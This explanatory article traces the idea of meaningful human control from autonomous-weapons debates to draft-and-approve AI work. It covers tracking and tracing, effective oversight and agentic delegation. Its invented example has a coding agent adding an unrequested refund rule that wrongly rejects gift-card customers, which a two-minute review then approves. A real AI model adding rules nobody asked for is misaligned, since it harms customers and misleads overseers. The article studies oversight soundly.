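# Meaningful human control over AI-generated work

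## Where did the demand for meaningful human control come from?

People have meaningful control over an automated system when it responds to the relevant human reasons and someone can fairly be held responsible for what it does. A British campaign group coined the phrase "meaningful human control" in 2013, in an argument about weapons that select their own targets. Philosophers, lawyers and engineers have since applied it to cars, hiring and medicine. It is now also relevant to ordinary office work in which an AI system produces a draft and a person approves it.

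In an invented example, an online shop loses money to fraudulent refund claims, and its manager wants stricter rules. The shop uses a coding agent, an AI system that plans, writes, runs and changes code over many steps. The agent rewrites the part of the program that issues refunds, runs the tests and submits a pull request, which is a proposed change to the shared code. Before any change goes live at this shop, it must pass code review, in which a colleague reads it and then accepts it, asks for corrections or rejects it. Mara, an engineer, spends two minutes on the review. She reads the agent's summary, skims some of the edited lines, sees that the tests passed and approves the change. A month later, the shop discovers that the new code refuses refunds to every customer who paid partly with a gift card.

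Mara clearly controlled the change in one sense, since it needed her approval and she could have withheld it. But she did not know about the gift cards, and if the shop now tells angry customers that the refusals were her decision, she could fairly object that she never made it. The two minutes alone don't settle whether she had control, because they may be more than enough for a three-line change.

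Her job that afternoon was draft-and-approve work, in which AI produces the text, code or decision and a person accepts, edits or rejects it. The puzzle about her approval is older than coding agents and began as a question about blame.

### The responsibility gap

In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Andreas Matthias asked who is to blame for what a machine does once it can learn. On the ordinary view, people are responsible for an outcome only if they had control over it, meaning they knew the relevant facts, could decide freely and had real alternatives. With ordinary machines, the manufacturer transfers this control to the operator through the operating manual. The manual specifies what the device will do, and the operator uses it on those terms, so it is clear who is responsible when something goes wrong. For example, a man who burns his house down with a candle is responsible for the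 fire, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible.

A machine that learns disrupts the usual way of assigning responsibility, because its rules change while it runs. Matthias described a lift in an office tower that adapts to the traffic in the building and one day leaves an executive waiting for half an hour on the 34th floor, at great cost to the business. The manufacturer could not have predicted or prevented this, though selling such lifts without a proper warning might be a separate fault. Nobody had enough control over the lift's behaviour to be fairly held responsible for the harm, a situation known as a responsibility gap.

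In *Killer Robots*, the philosopher Robert Sparrow (2007) asked who could be held responsible if an aircraft directed by artificial intelligence deliberately bombed soldiers who had laid down their weapons. Its programmers may have warned the buyers that it could choose wrongly, and a system that learns from experience will make choices they could neither foresee nor control. Blaming them would be like blaming parents for what their grown children do. The commanding officer might be held responsible for accepting the risk of using the weapon, just as an officer who orders artillery fire accepts the risk that shells will land off target. But the more a weapon selects its own targets, which a shell does not do, the less fair it is to punish the officer for the selection. Punishing the machine would be meaningless because it cannot suffer. Sparrow held that a just war requires someone to be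 answerable for the deaths in it, and concluded that sending such weapons into war would be unethical.

The obvious solution is to have a person approve each decision, and both writers considered it. Matthias discussed it in a footnote about a system that diagnoses lung cancer from biopsy images. An expert could check every diagnosis and take responsibility for it, but the system was meant for places without an expert, and anyone who could supply one for every machine would not need the machines. Sparrow accepted that human approval would avoid the problem for a time, but he doubted that armies would keep it, because battles are getting faster, enemies can attack the link between a weapon and its overseer, and a force that waits for human approval loses to one that does not. He also raised a problem closer to Mara's. A fighter pilot may make the final decision to fire but rely on computer-drawn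 icons that mark each aircraft as friend or foe. If the icons are wrong, it is unclear how much of the decision was the pilot's.

Unlike the rural clinic, Mara's shop has an expert, but that expert may not check the work. Matthias assumes in his footnote that an expert who approves a result has also verified it. Yet draft-and-approve work saves time only if approving takes much less effort than doing the job, so one has to measure how much experts still verify.

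Some philosophers deny that there is a responsibility gap to close. Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, replied to Sparrow that the military chain of command already settles who answers for what. Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, proposed "blank check" responsibility, under which a person of sufficiently high standing accepts responsibility for what the machines do. Either scheme would identify someone to hold responsible, as would a rule that whoever approves a pull request owns the consequences. But the Delft philosophers Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, pointed out that criminal responsibility usually requires knowledge, intention, capacity and opportunity. Blaming someone without these may be unfair and may also fail in court.

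### A demand about weapons

The phrase "meaningful human control" came out of a dispute with the British government. Article 36's *Killer Robots* (2013), the policy paper that introduced the demand, starts from a contradiction in the government's position. In March 2013 a defence minister told the House of Lords that weapons would always operate under human control. But a 2011 Ministry of Defence doctrine note had said that letting an unmanned aircraft fire based on its own sensors, with no human authorising the shot, would be only a small technical step and could be entirely legal.

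Article 36 argued that a promise of "human control" was not enough, because a human will always set some parameters for a weapon's mission. The group asked for meaningful human control over individual attacks. Under this standard, the people who plan and launch an attack need adequate information about the target area, why the system proposed a given object as a target, the mission's aims and the weapon's effects. A human must start the attack by a positive action, and those who weigh the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for the result.

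The words "individual attacks" matter because the laws of war call for human judgement about each attack. In a later background paper, Article 36 (2016) warned that autonomy could broaden what counts as an attack. If a single "attack" comes to include many strikes over a wide area and a long period, one judgement covers them all, and the requirement loses most of its meaning even though nobody has formally broken it. Software has a similar problem, because Mara approves one pull request at a time, whether it contains three lines or three thousand.

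In *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, Horowitz and Scharre (2015) of the Center for a New American Security, an American think tank, warned that without a definition the phrase risked being "only a pleasant-sounding catchphrase". They also objected to definitions that were too strict. The International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a campaigning group of experts, wanted commanders to have full awareness of the target area and a means of calling off an attack quickly. Horowitz and Scharre replied that people have fought without full awareness since at least the catapult, and that nobody can call back a rock in flight. A standard that warfare has almost never met does little to show what is new about autonomous weapons.

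Horowitz and Scharre illustrated the other extreme with an example they credited to the philosopher Peter Asaro. A person sits in a room and must press a button that fires a weapon every time a light bulb goes on. A human fires the weapon, but the control is "far from meaningful" because the person knows nothing about the target or the consequences. A pilot who fires at an enemy aircraft beyond visual range also relies on sensors and computers for everything they know about the engagement, and may have only seconds to decide. Horowitz and Scharre nonetheless counted the pilot as in control, because the pilot combines the readings with other knowledge of the weapon and the situation and judges whether the shot is lawful. Sparrow had been less sure about a very similar case, and the disagreement seems to depend on how far a person can check the machine's reports against other information.

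Horowitz and Scharre drew three components of meaningful control from such cases. Operators make informed, conscious decisions; they have enough information to be sure that the action is lawful; and designers, testers and trainers have done what is necessary for operators to control the weapon effectively. The third component gives part of the control to people who do their work well before the weapon is fired and may be far away when it is.

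The light bulb example also shows why a human action does not by itself close the responsibility gap. The gap opens because nobody has the knowledge and the choice that fair blame requires, and a person who presses on cue has neither. Adding that person only lengthens the causal chain and provides somebody convenient to blame. Mara is somewhere between that person and the pilot, and the green mark she sees when the tests pass is uncomfortably like the bulb. She would be closer to the pilot if she had knowledge from outside the pull request, such as how the shop's refunds work and which customers pay in unusual ways.

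### What governments agreed to

Many governments welcomed the phrase "meaningful human control" before anyone had settled its meaning. They were discussing autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a United Nations treaty that restricts certain weapons. *Killer Robots and the Concept of Meaningful Human Control* (2016), a memorandum by Human Rights Watch and IHRC, a Harvard law clinic, counted at least nine states that raised human control in 2014 and at least 27 in 2015. Most of these states either supported requiring meaningful human control or wanted to explore the idea.

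The phrase appealed to people partly because it was vague. UNIDIR's *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2014), from the UN's disarmament research institute, praised it as a common language that people could use without technical training. It also recorded that speakers were already leaving out what was to be controlled, so that some meant attacks and others meant weapon systems. Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019) credited the phrase with a "constructive ambiguity" that helped states to talk and let them avoid the difficult question of where automation ends and autonomy begins. Article 36 defended the vagueness, arguing that "meaningful" was a placeholder for a definition states still had to write, and that "appropriate" or "effective" would have been no clearer.

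States did not write the demand for meaningful human control. According to *Expert Meeting on Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2016), a report by the International Committee of the Red Cross, there was broad agreement by 2016 that humans must keep control over weapons and the use of force, but "less clarity" beyond that. At the talks of August 2018, some governments said discussions should continue partly because there was no common understanding of human control. The session ran eight hours over and ended without recommending either a treaty or a political declaration, ICT4Peace (2018) reported. The United Nations' *Report of the 2018 session of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2018) lists ten possible guiding principles. One of them retains "human responsibility" for decisions on the use of weapons because accountability cannot pass to machines. None of the ten contains the words "meaningful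 human control". Governments had agreed that a person must be responsible for the use of a weapon, but had not settled what that person must know or be able to do.

In 2018, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven complained that policy-makers and designers had no detailed theory of meaningful human control, and proposed one based on two conditions, tracking and tracing. Liu and Xu (2025) reported in *Human-controllable AI* that there was still no universally accepted definition.

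### In, on and out of the loop

Older terms describe the person's role. With a human in the loop, a person must act before the system's output takes effect. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. With the human out of the loop, the system acts and no one can intervene. Mara is in the loop. She would have been on the loop if the shop had let the agent merge its own changes while she watched a running list of them and could reverse any she disliked.

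These terms describe a person's position but not how well the person fills it. The button-presser is in the loop but controls almost nothing. Horowitz and Scharre counted at least 30 countries with defensive systems that shoot down incoming missiles, rockets or aircraft too fast for a human to approve each shot. A person decides the rules of engagement, switches the system on, supervises it and can switch it off. That person is only on the loop, yet Horowitz and Scharre regarded the control as meaningful. UNIDIR considered the newer phrase's emphasis on the quality of control an advantage.

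A person in the loop may still fail to provide meaningful control. The person may have too little information or too few options. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven added that the person may also be unable to respond properly in the circumstances or may misjudge what the system can do. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, can affect even people who have all the information they need.

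The same concerns apply outside weapons, and the demand soon spread to other fields. *Introduction to meaningful human control of artificially intelligent systems* (Abbink, Amoroso and colleagues, 2024) opens a research handbook that covers transport, decision support and health care as well as the military. The driver of a partly automated car may have no time to take over when the automation reaches its limits. Recruitment software can influence a manager's choice of candidates even though the manager makes the choice, and medical tools can amplify existing biases in diagnosis or treatment.

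Generated text and code extend the idea to work that does nothing until someone signs it, sends it or merges it, whereas a missile defence system or an automated car acts directly on the world. A doctor with a drafted note or a lawyer with a drafted brief is still in something like the position of Sparrow's pilot, even though having a person in the loop every time makes this arrangement the most reassuring on paper. They judge something they did not compose, often with the help of information from the system that composed it. Mara, for example, approved the refund change after reading a summary written by the agent that proposed it.

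## What conditions must human control meet?

Whether Mara had meaningful control over the refund change depends on what control requires. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven gave the most influential answer, which consists of two conditions. The tracking condition requires a system's behaviour to change as the relevant human reasons and the relevant facts change. The tracing condition requires at least one person who designs or uses the system to understand it, technically and morally, well enough to answer for what it does. They regarded both conditions as necessary and based them on an older theory about when people are responsible for their everyday actions.

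### Guidance control

Philosophers have long disagreed about whether people can be responsible for actions that have causes. Some believe responsibility requires a special human power to act outside the chain of causes. On that view, no one seems to be responsible for a decision handed to a machine, since the machine lacks this power. Compatibilists believe a person can be responsible for an action that has causes, as long as the person had the right kind of rational control over it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven took no side in the general dispute, but they worked from a compatibilist theory because it leaves open the possibility that people keep control of what they do through machines.

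The theory depends on a distinction between what Fischer (1999), in *The Value of Moral Responsibility*, called regulative control and guidance control. A person with regulative control has real alternatives, while a person with guidance control directs their own behaviour as free agents do but may have no alternative. Fischer held that responsibility requires only guidance control, whereas Matthias started from the ordinary view that a responsible person must have had a real choice.

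Suppose Mara had read the refund change carefully and approved it for good reasons, but her manager had already decided, without telling her, to merge it whatever she said. She could not have kept the change out of the shop's program. On Fischer's view, she may still be responsible for it, because her approval came from her own reading and judgement and the manager never had to step in.

In *Moral Responsibility for Actions*, a chapter of a book first published in 1998, Fischer and Ravizza (2012) explained guidance control through the process that leads to an action, which they called the mechanism. A person has guidance control only if the mechanism responds to reasons and is the person's own.

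Someone with agoraphobia may see a person in the street who needs help, agree that there is every reason to go out, and still stay indoors. The mechanism behind this behaviour does not respond to reasons, even strong ones that the person accepts. A mechanism is responsive enough if it would lead the person to recognise strong reasons and act on them in a broad enough range of circumstances, even if not in all of them. We imagine those circumstances only to test the mechanism that actually operated. The person need not have been able to bring them about, so guidance control does not depend on having alternatives.

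A mechanism is the person's own if they have taken responsibility for it. They must see that their decisions affect the world and that other people may praise or blame them for the effects, and they must have good evidence for both beliefs. Someone who settles an important matter by tossing a coin is responsible for the result because they knowingly chose a random method. A brainwashed person may respond to reasons very well, but the mechanism is not their own because the reasons are somebody else's.

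### Tracking

Fischer and Ravizza were mainly thinking of what goes on inside one person's head. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven widened the mechanism to include machines and other people, drawing on philosophers who argue that the mind extends beyond the brain. At Mara's shop, the mechanism behind the refund change would include the manager's instruction, the coding agent, the tests, the code review rules and Mara.

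To explain how such a mixture could respond to reasons, they borrowed a test from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge. Nozick asked what is missing when a belief is true and well supported but isn't knowledge. In their example, a television viewer is watching Federer lead Nadal in a Wimbledon final and goes to make coffee. The viewer comes back, sees Federer serving for the match, switches off and concludes that he has won. But it had started to rain, and the broadcaster was showing the previous year's final between the same players. Play later resumes and Federer wins. The viewer's belief is true and well supported, but it isn't knowledge, because the viewer would have believed it even if Federer had lost.

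Nozick therefore added two conditions to the requirement that a person, S, truly believes a claim, P:

- If P were false, S would not believe it.
- If P were true, S would believe it.

The second condition extends beyond the actual case, in which S believes P and P is true, to slightly different circumstances. This rules out S being right only by luck. A belief that meets both conditions follows the fact as a thermometer reading follows the temperature.

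Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven used a program that sorts photographs of wolves and huskies to show why a good record is not enough. The program has sorted every new photograph correctly. But it only detects snow, because most of the wolves in its training photographs were standing in snow and the huskies were not. It would label a husky in snow as a wolf, and nobody could tell this from its record until someone tried such a photograph.

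Meaningful human control requires a system to track both facts and reasons. A weapon, for example, must detect children near a target if they are there, and must not report them if they aren't. Its behaviour must also change if the people deploying it would have good reason to change the plan. Perfect reliability isn't necessary, and the two philosophers left room for systems that work by probabilities. The reliability required depends on the use.

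The same test applies to the refund change. If the manager had asked for extra checks on claims above a certain amount, the agent would presumably have written different code, so the code tracked the manager's instruction. Now suppose that the shop's published policy, or the law, guaranteed refunds however the customer had paid. If the agent never consulted the policy or the law, and neither the tests nor Mara's review covered them, the code would have been the same, so it did not track those reasons.

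It may not have tracked the facts about fraud either. The agent might have found gift cards in many of the old fraudulent claims and written a rule against them. The rule could then flag an honest customer for having a gift card, just as the husky was mistaken for a wolf because of the snow. It could score very well on last year's fraud and pass the tests without anyone noticing the problem.

Researchers can apply this kind of test to working systems. *CARE-Drive* (2026) is a framework for checking whether a driving model's decisions respond systematically to human reasons that the testers specify. Deciding which reasons belong in the test is often the hard part. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven required only that the reasons be human and relevant in the circumstances, and they acknowledged that deciding what is relevant involves a moral judgement. A manager worried about fraud and a customer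 waiting for a refund could both accept the tracking condition and still disagree about whether the shop's code meets it.

### Tracing

A driver who is too drunk to control a car may still be responsible for a crash. The driver lacked the capacities for responsible action at the moment of impact, but chose to drink earlier that evening, knowing that a drive home would follow. Philosophers use the term "tracing" for following responsibility back to an earlier choice. Tracing can also lead to another person, such as someone who secretly drugged the driver's tea.

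The drunk driver is one person acting at two different times, but with automated systems, responsibility may trace back through many people and machines. Modern airliners, for example, have collision avoidance systems that can steer an aircraft out of danger in an emergency that lasts a fraction of a second. The pilot can override the system but normally defers to it, because there is no time to examine it. So the pilot has a duty to check beforehand that the system will allow them to do what they ought to do, or to have someone else check. A pilot who could have checked but didn't may be responsible for a later collision. But pilots also have to rely on engineers, inspectors and mechanics, and if one of them did their job badly, that person may be responsible instead. Designers have a matching duty to build systems that users can reasonably check.

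Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven derived their second condition from these cases. At least one person who designs or uses the system must understand what it can do and what effects it may have. That person must also understand that others may legitimately blame them for those effects.

The same person must understand both what the system can do and that they will answer for its use. The programmers of a weapon may know its limits very well but assume that commanders will answer for its use. The commanders may accept that responsibility but overestimate what the weapon can do. Together they have the understanding that the condition requires, but there is a responsibility gap because no one person has both parts of it.

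Mara's shop may have a similar gap. The company that sells the coding agent may know how often the agent adds unrequested rules, but its terms of use make the customer responsible for the consequences. The manager knows the refund policy but may be unable to read the code. Mara can read the code and expects colleagues to come to her if it fails, but she doesn't know that it affects gift cards.

Whether Mara still meets the condition depends on how strictly one reads it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven wrote that the person must understand the system or be "in the position to understand" it. Mara had the whole change on her screen, so in a loose sense she was in that position. But they also wrote that a system's actions must be traceable to "relevant understanding and endorsing by some human person", and she endorsed code she had mostly not read. *The Journal of Prompt-Engineered (Moral)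 Philosophy* (2025), a proposal for documenting the use of AI in ethics research, sets the stricter condition that the person directing the AI must have understood the output and must endorse it as their own intellectual contribution.

The strict reading seems better for approvals. The loose reading ignores how long a change is and how much time the reviewer has, so almost any reviewer would count as being in a position to understand it. Tracing can still take the available time into account. If Mara skimmed the code because she wanted to leave early, responsibility leads back to her, as it does to the drunk driver. But if the manager had set a daily quota that left two minutes for each review, knowing that the quality of the reviews would suffer, much of the responsibility leads back to the manager.

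Tracing is also supposed to prevent harm. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven wanted someone in the chain to be able and motivated to act before anything goes wrong, and they doubted that a legal duty alone would ensure this. A commander who does not feel responsible for what a weapon does may fail the condition even if the law is clear. *Meaningful human control* (2021) develops the two conditions into four properties that designers can build for.

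### Control without a careful approver

Neither condition explicitly requires a person to approve the system's work. The system must track the relevant reasons of some human, who may be a designer, programmer or legislator. The person who understands the system doesn't have to be the one who signs off its work. Liu and Xu likewise noted that tracking may not take the form of any direct human action.

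People can therefore keep control even when someone approves a change carelessly. Suppose a payments engineer at the shop, Tomas, has spent months turning the refund policy and the relevant law into tests that every change must pass before it goes live. He updates the tests whenever the policy changes, understands what the agent tends to get wrong, and accepts that he must explain any failure in this part of the program. An agent submits a new refund rule, and Mara does her job badly by approving it without reading it. But if the policy had been different, Tomas would have written different tests and different code would have passed them, so the shop may well have meaningful control over its refunds.

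Control can also fail even when someone approves the work carefully. Mara might spend an afternoon on the change and understand every line. But if the policy document on her desk is two years out of date, and nobody has told her or the agent about a new consumer law, the code will still fail to respond to the reasons that matter.

Skimming can still be harmful. Users have their own duty to check that a system responds to the relevant reasons, and Mara can leave the checking to Tomas only if she has some grounds for thinking he has done it.

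People who write about weapons had disagreed over a similar question. Mary Ellen O'Connell and Peter Asaro insisted that a human operator must take a "near-time decision" to start each attack. Mark Roorda replied that commanders keep enough control if they follow a proper procedure, such as NATO's for choosing targets, before they deploy the weapon. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agreed with Roorda that people can control events from a distance, but thought he relied too much on existing procedures. They cited a list by Dan Saxon, a former war crimes prosecutor, of what a general would have to consider before using an autonomous weapon. It includes the weapon's accuracy, its ability to comply with the laws of war in that particular place, the chance that an enemy could tamper with its software, and the training of its operators. A procedure can require a general to weigh all this even if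 the general is unable to do so. Similarly, a rule can require reviewers to understand every change even if they are unable to.

Meaningful human control also does not guarantee good behaviour. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven described a commander who knows that a weapon cannot comply with the laws of war and uses it for an unlawful attack to gain a military advantage. In their view, the weapon satisfies both conditions because it serves the commander's aims, and the commander understands it and is clearly to blame. If the manager at Mara's shop had wanted to cheat people with gift cards and knew that the new code would do so, the refusals would have been wrong even though they were under human control.

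### Near and distant reasons

A driver usually has several reasons for a single turn. The driver may steer right to leave the motorway, but also to get home, and perhaps to get an early night that will help at work the next day. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio (2019), in *Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness*, arranged such reasons by how closely they influence what a system does. Proximal (near) reasons, like the intention to brake, are simple and usually come just before the behaviour. More general reasons that come earlier, like the plan to get home safely, are distal (distant). Laws, social norms and values are more distant still, and often belong to other people, such as legislators.

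They applied the scale to a fatal crash in 2016, in which a Tesla on Autopilot failed to recognise a lorry crossing the road and drove into it, killing the driver. Tesla argued that the driver had not been monitoring the car properly. The car did respond to his near reasons, since it would have slowed down if he had braked in time. But he also wanted to arrive alive, and the car responded poorly to that. It did not detect the lorry and could not detect that he was unready to take over. A better system might have slowed down gradually and stopped in the emergency lane after he ignored its warnings.

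Mecacci and Santoni de Sio concluded from this that adding automation can increase human control if it makes the system respond better to the reasons people care about. They suggested, as a simple illustrative rule, that the system should respond to the nearest reason that does not conflict with a more distant one.

They imagined how a car might follow this rule on a winter night. Lucy doesn't trust autopilots and is steering herself through thick fog when the car swerves around a wreck she hasn't seen. It has overridden her steering to serve her own plan to get home safely. John later reaches the same wreck. He knows he ought to stop and help, but he is tired and presses the accelerator. The car disables the pedals, pulls over and tells him to get out and help, because a legal duty to rescue is more distant on the scale than his plan for the evening.

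Mecacci and Santoni de Sio did not recommend such cars. They said that reasonable people may disagree about the moral question of which reasons should take priority, and that a different rule could give drivers more freedom. Even so, John's case is uncomfortable for their account because his car satisfies the tracking condition better than an ordinary one would, even though he has lost all power over it.

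The refund code had roughly the opposite fault. It served a near reason, stopping the fraudulent claims, but not the more distant reasons of keeping honest customers and obeying the law.

Distant reasons are especially easy to miss when an agent takes many small steps. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) describes the head of a research group who lets an AI agent manage her correspondence. During one week the agent declines several meetings, each time sensibly, because the slot is taken or the topic is minor. But most of the refusals go to students, because they tend to ask at short notice. She cares a great deal about supervising students and would reject this pattern if she saw it, but she could not have noticed it from any single refusal.

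Baum and colleagues concluded that a person cannot supply distant reasons by intervening in one action after another. Those reasons have to be in place before the agent starts, in a form that the agent can follow and the person can later inspect. Approving every message would also defeat the purpose of having the agent. Mara's reviews have the same limitation, since she could decide reasonably on each pull request and still miss a year-long drift towards refusing refunds.

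### Reasons that really count

Some critics doubt that human control is the right thing to demand. The philosopher Herman Veluwenkamp accepted the demand but objected that its defenders had been vague about what a reason is. A motivating reason is a consideration that moves somebody to act. A normative reason is one that really counts in favour of the action, whether or not it moves anybody. The two can differ when people make mistakes. Suppose the manager at Mara's shop believes that nearly everyone who pays with a gift card is a thief. This belief may move the manager to refuse them refunds, but if it is false, it gives the shop no good reason to do so. Code that carried out the manager's wishes would then respond to a motivating reason but not to the normative one.

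Veluwenkamp drew on the idea of guidance control to argue that systems must track normative reasons. People with a severe addiction act on motives, since they want the drug and believe that a certain action will get it. But they cannot respond to the good reasons to stop, which is why theories like Fischer and Ravizza's excuse them. If meaningful human control gets its appeal from such theories, it should also concern normative reasons.

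The argument is persuasive but hard to reconcile with the verdict on the unlawful attack. The commander's desire for a military advantage is a motivating reason, while the normative reasons presumably count against the attack, so on Veluwenkamp's reading the weapon would seem to fail the tracking condition. The commander is still to blame, because the attack traces back to someone who understood it, but the attack would no longer be a clear case of meaningful human control used for a bad end. On this reading, control could serve a bad end only where the failure to respond to good reasons was limited.

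Veluwenkamp also saw a difficulty for his own reading, which Baum and colleagues took up. On some moral theories, everyone has a reason to do whatever makes the world better. Mara, the manager and the maker of the coding agent would then all have the same reason to refund honest customers. Establishing that the code responds to this reason would not show who should answer for the code, although defenders of tracking had hoped that tracking would help to assign responsibility.

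Baum and colleagues replied that people have many of their reasons because of the roles they occupy. The head of the research group has a special reason to make time for her students that a stranger lacks, because she is their supervisor. An agent that follows such reasons is following the supervisor's reasons. They accepted that this limits the theory to cases in which somebody's role supplies the reasons. Veluwenkamp preferred to leave responsibility to the tracing condition alone. That seems simpler for the shop. Tracking would help establish whether the refund code served the right reasons, and tracing would identify who has to answer for it.

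### The power to intervene

John's car shows that tracking and tracing do not give any particular person the ability to intervene, meaning the practical power to correct, refuse or stop what the AI does in the time available. The person who must press a button whenever a light comes on lacks this power. Policy accounts put much more weight on the ability to intervene. Requiring a "near-time decision" means requiring that somebody be able to refuse each attack, and Saxon's list for generals includes whether they or their staff could deactivate the weapon immediately.

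Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, worked out what such a person needs. They began with the purpose of oversight, which they took to be mainly the reduction of risk, and argued that an overseer is effective only if they meet four conditions:

- **Causal power.** The overseer can make a real difference to the system or its effects. A factory robot may need a stop button, while for a tool that ranks university applicants it may be enough that the overseer can disregard the ranking. A broken stop button is only a "pseudo-option".
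- **Epistemic access.** The overseer knows enough about what the system is doing, what could go wrong, and what each possible intervention would achieve. Perfect knowledge is unnecessary.
- **Self-control.** The overseer can decide on a course of action and carry it out. Exhaustion can undermine this, and so can a job so dull that nobody could keep their mind on it.
- **Fitting intentions.** The overseer wants to do the job properly. A racist who supervises university admissions could have all the power and knowledge required and use them to push down applicants of colour.

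In their view, the first three conditions together make a person morally responsible, so an effective overseer is a responsible person with fitting intentions. All four conditions come in degrees, and how much of each is enough depends on the setting. Speed alone does not rule out control. For example, a worker who sees that a robot is about to injure someone and hits the stop button by reflex still counts as self-controlled.

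Mara had causal power, since she could have rejected the change, but her epistemic access was poor. Sterz and colleagues observed that time pressure often reduces an overseer's knowledge and, in extreme cases, removes the power to act. Her intentions may also have been divided. They gave the example of a personnel manager who must prevent unfair hiring and also invite only the best candidates. These goals may conflict if fairness means inviting people who look weaker on paper. A reviewer whose boss also counts how many changes she ships is in a similar position. Accountability can also backfire, because overseers who must write a report every time they overrule a system may stop overruling it.

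*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) connects the four conditions to the quality of the overseer's job. Designers cannot prevent an overseer from having bad intentions, but motivating and satisfying work may make good intentions more likely.

These conditions describe one person in one situation, whereas tracking is a property of the whole system, and somebody who did their part months earlier can satisfy tracing. The two accounts often support each other. If Mara had noticed the rule about gift cards and rejected it, the shop's system as a whole would have responded to the right reasons even though the agent had not. But Tomas's tests could have achieved the same result without an effective reviewer. The accounts also differ on bad intentions. The commander who orders an unlawful attack is in control according to Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, but would not be an effective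 overseer.

Sterz and colleagues' definition and Fischer's theory differ again if the manager has secretly decided to merge the refund change whatever Mara says, which makes her power to reject it a pseudo-option. Under the definition, she is not responsible for preventing the harm, however carefully she reads. Fischer's theory leaves room to hold her responsible for a change that she freely approved. *Don't blame me* (2026) reports an experiment on how people in such a position see themselves. Participants who oversaw a drone without a meaningful choice felt that they knew less than participants who had one, and saw a weaker link between their own actions and the drone's crash. These feelings do not determine who is responsible, but they may affect how hard people look for mistakes. If Mara found out that her rejections changed nothing, she would have little reason to spend even two minutes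 on the next review.

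## Do the conditions fit work made with AI?

Tracking and tracing are easiest to apply when somebody has given a system its purpose in advance. For example, if a driver wants to get home, one can ask whether the car responds to that aim. Cao (2026) argued in *What Makes Creation Human?* that generated work often starts without a definite aim, because people find out what they want by looking at drafts. Coding agents usually do get a purpose, such as reducing fraudulent refunds, but they choose the steps towards it themselves, and perhaps nobody has considered those steps beforehand.

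### When reasons form during the work

In one of Cao's examples, someone asks an image generator for a picture of a cat in boots and gets one. The system followed the request perfectly, but the request specified very little, so the generator's default style determined nearly everything about the picture. Further prompts may not change this if the person only reacts to what the system makes easy.

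Systems that learn a user's tastes can add to the problem. The system offers something similar to what the user liked before, the user accepts it, and the next prediction matches the old taste even more closely. Cao called this a preference-locking loop. A system may have learned that someone used to like blue without responding to their current reason for using it in a particular picture.

A tool can also influence the standards by which people judge its work. In *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science*, Ratti (2026) adapted tracking and tracing to research, with an example from cancer genomics. Biologists in that field have wanted to explain cancer as a mechanism with identifiable parts. Large machine-learning models rarely yield such explanations, but they classify tumours well, and biologists can check the classes against clinical and laboratory measurements.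 Biologists who rely on the models therefore keep control of the classification, but using the models also pushes them towards valuing classification above explanation. Similarly, an office that uses AI could start to judge its letters by their fluency, which AI supplies easily.

Cao proposed to replace the tracking of a fixed aim with dynamic-reflexive tracking, which has four conditions:

- The person's reasons can form and change over time, as unexpected results and new material appear.
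- The person takes up these changes reflectively, by accepting, rejecting or rethinking them, and does not simply drift towards whatever the system offers.
- The reasons have a real effect on the course of the work.
- The person can contest what the system does by default and redirect the work, if necessary in a direction the system never suggested.

Cao kept a minimal version of the tracing condition, which requires that some identifiable person understand what the AI did in the work and answer for the main choices.

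Suppose Mara's shop has to write to the customers whose refunds it wrongly refused. Two employees, Nadia and Owen, each draft a letter with AI and by coincidence end up with identical text. Nadia first wanted a short, reassuring note. The first draft said that some customers "may have experienced difficulties", and reading it made her realise that the shop ought to admit its mistake. The next draft admitted it but told customers to apply again. She decided that they shouldn't have to, checked with the manager that the shop could pay them automatically, and had that promise added to the letter. Owen asked for an apology, received four versions and picked the third because he liked its tone.

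Nadia meets all four conditions. Owen is harder to judge, because he had the same power to reject and redirect, and his taste affected the result, since he would have picked another version if he had wanted something more formal. But his taste in tone had nothing to do with the promise to pay automatically. If the third version had told customers to apply again, he would presumably have sent that. He got the promise right only by luck, like the tennis viewer who was right about Federer.

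Nobody could discover this difference by reading the letters. Owen might give an excellent explanation afterwards of why the shop should pay automatically. Cao anticipated such invented reasons, and so required that a reason affect the work while it was under way. The evidence would be in the drafts each person rejected and in what changed next, though Cao offered no way of measuring it. A writer who can say only that "something is wrong here" may still be steering, provided that she keeps rejecting the same fault and the work changes as a result.

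All this would be too demanding for most office work. Cao wanted to protect creative agency and authorship, rather than safety or accountability, and accepts that some kinds of work need less explicit reflection than others. For a routine letter, a careful check seems to work just as well. If Owen had compared the third version with the refund policy and asked the manager about the promise, his approval would no longer have depended on luck, even though he had not steered the writing. Making him develop his own reasons over several drafts would take longer without making the letter more accurate. When the purpose of the work is already settled, the original tracking condition is enough.

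People cannot always tell beforehand which work is routine. The refund change looked routine, but the manager, who wanted stricter rules, may never have thought about customers who pay partly with a gift card. In that case, the manager had no view about them for the code to follow. The manager could have formed one if somebody had pointed out how the draft treated those customers. Cao's first condition therefore matters even for ordinary code when a draft contains a choice that nobody has made.

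### What to settle before an agent acts

An agent may make dozens of such choices before anyone sees a draft. Baum and colleagues describe a research-group lead whose agent kept declining meetings with her students. She also expects the agent to keep unpublished manuscripts confidential. A human assistant would probably have learned this from training and from talking to her, but she cannot count on an agent to learn it that way, so she has to make the expectation explicit.

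Baum and colleagues proposed that the person who delegates the work should write a "normative agenda" for the agent. In it, the person states the purposes of the work and which of them comes first when they conflict. The person also limits the actions, tools and data the agent may use, lists the wider considerations that should guide it in cases the rules don't cover, and specifies when it must stop and hand the decision to a person. The agenda governs everything the agent does in that role, so it covers more than approval of a plan for one task would.

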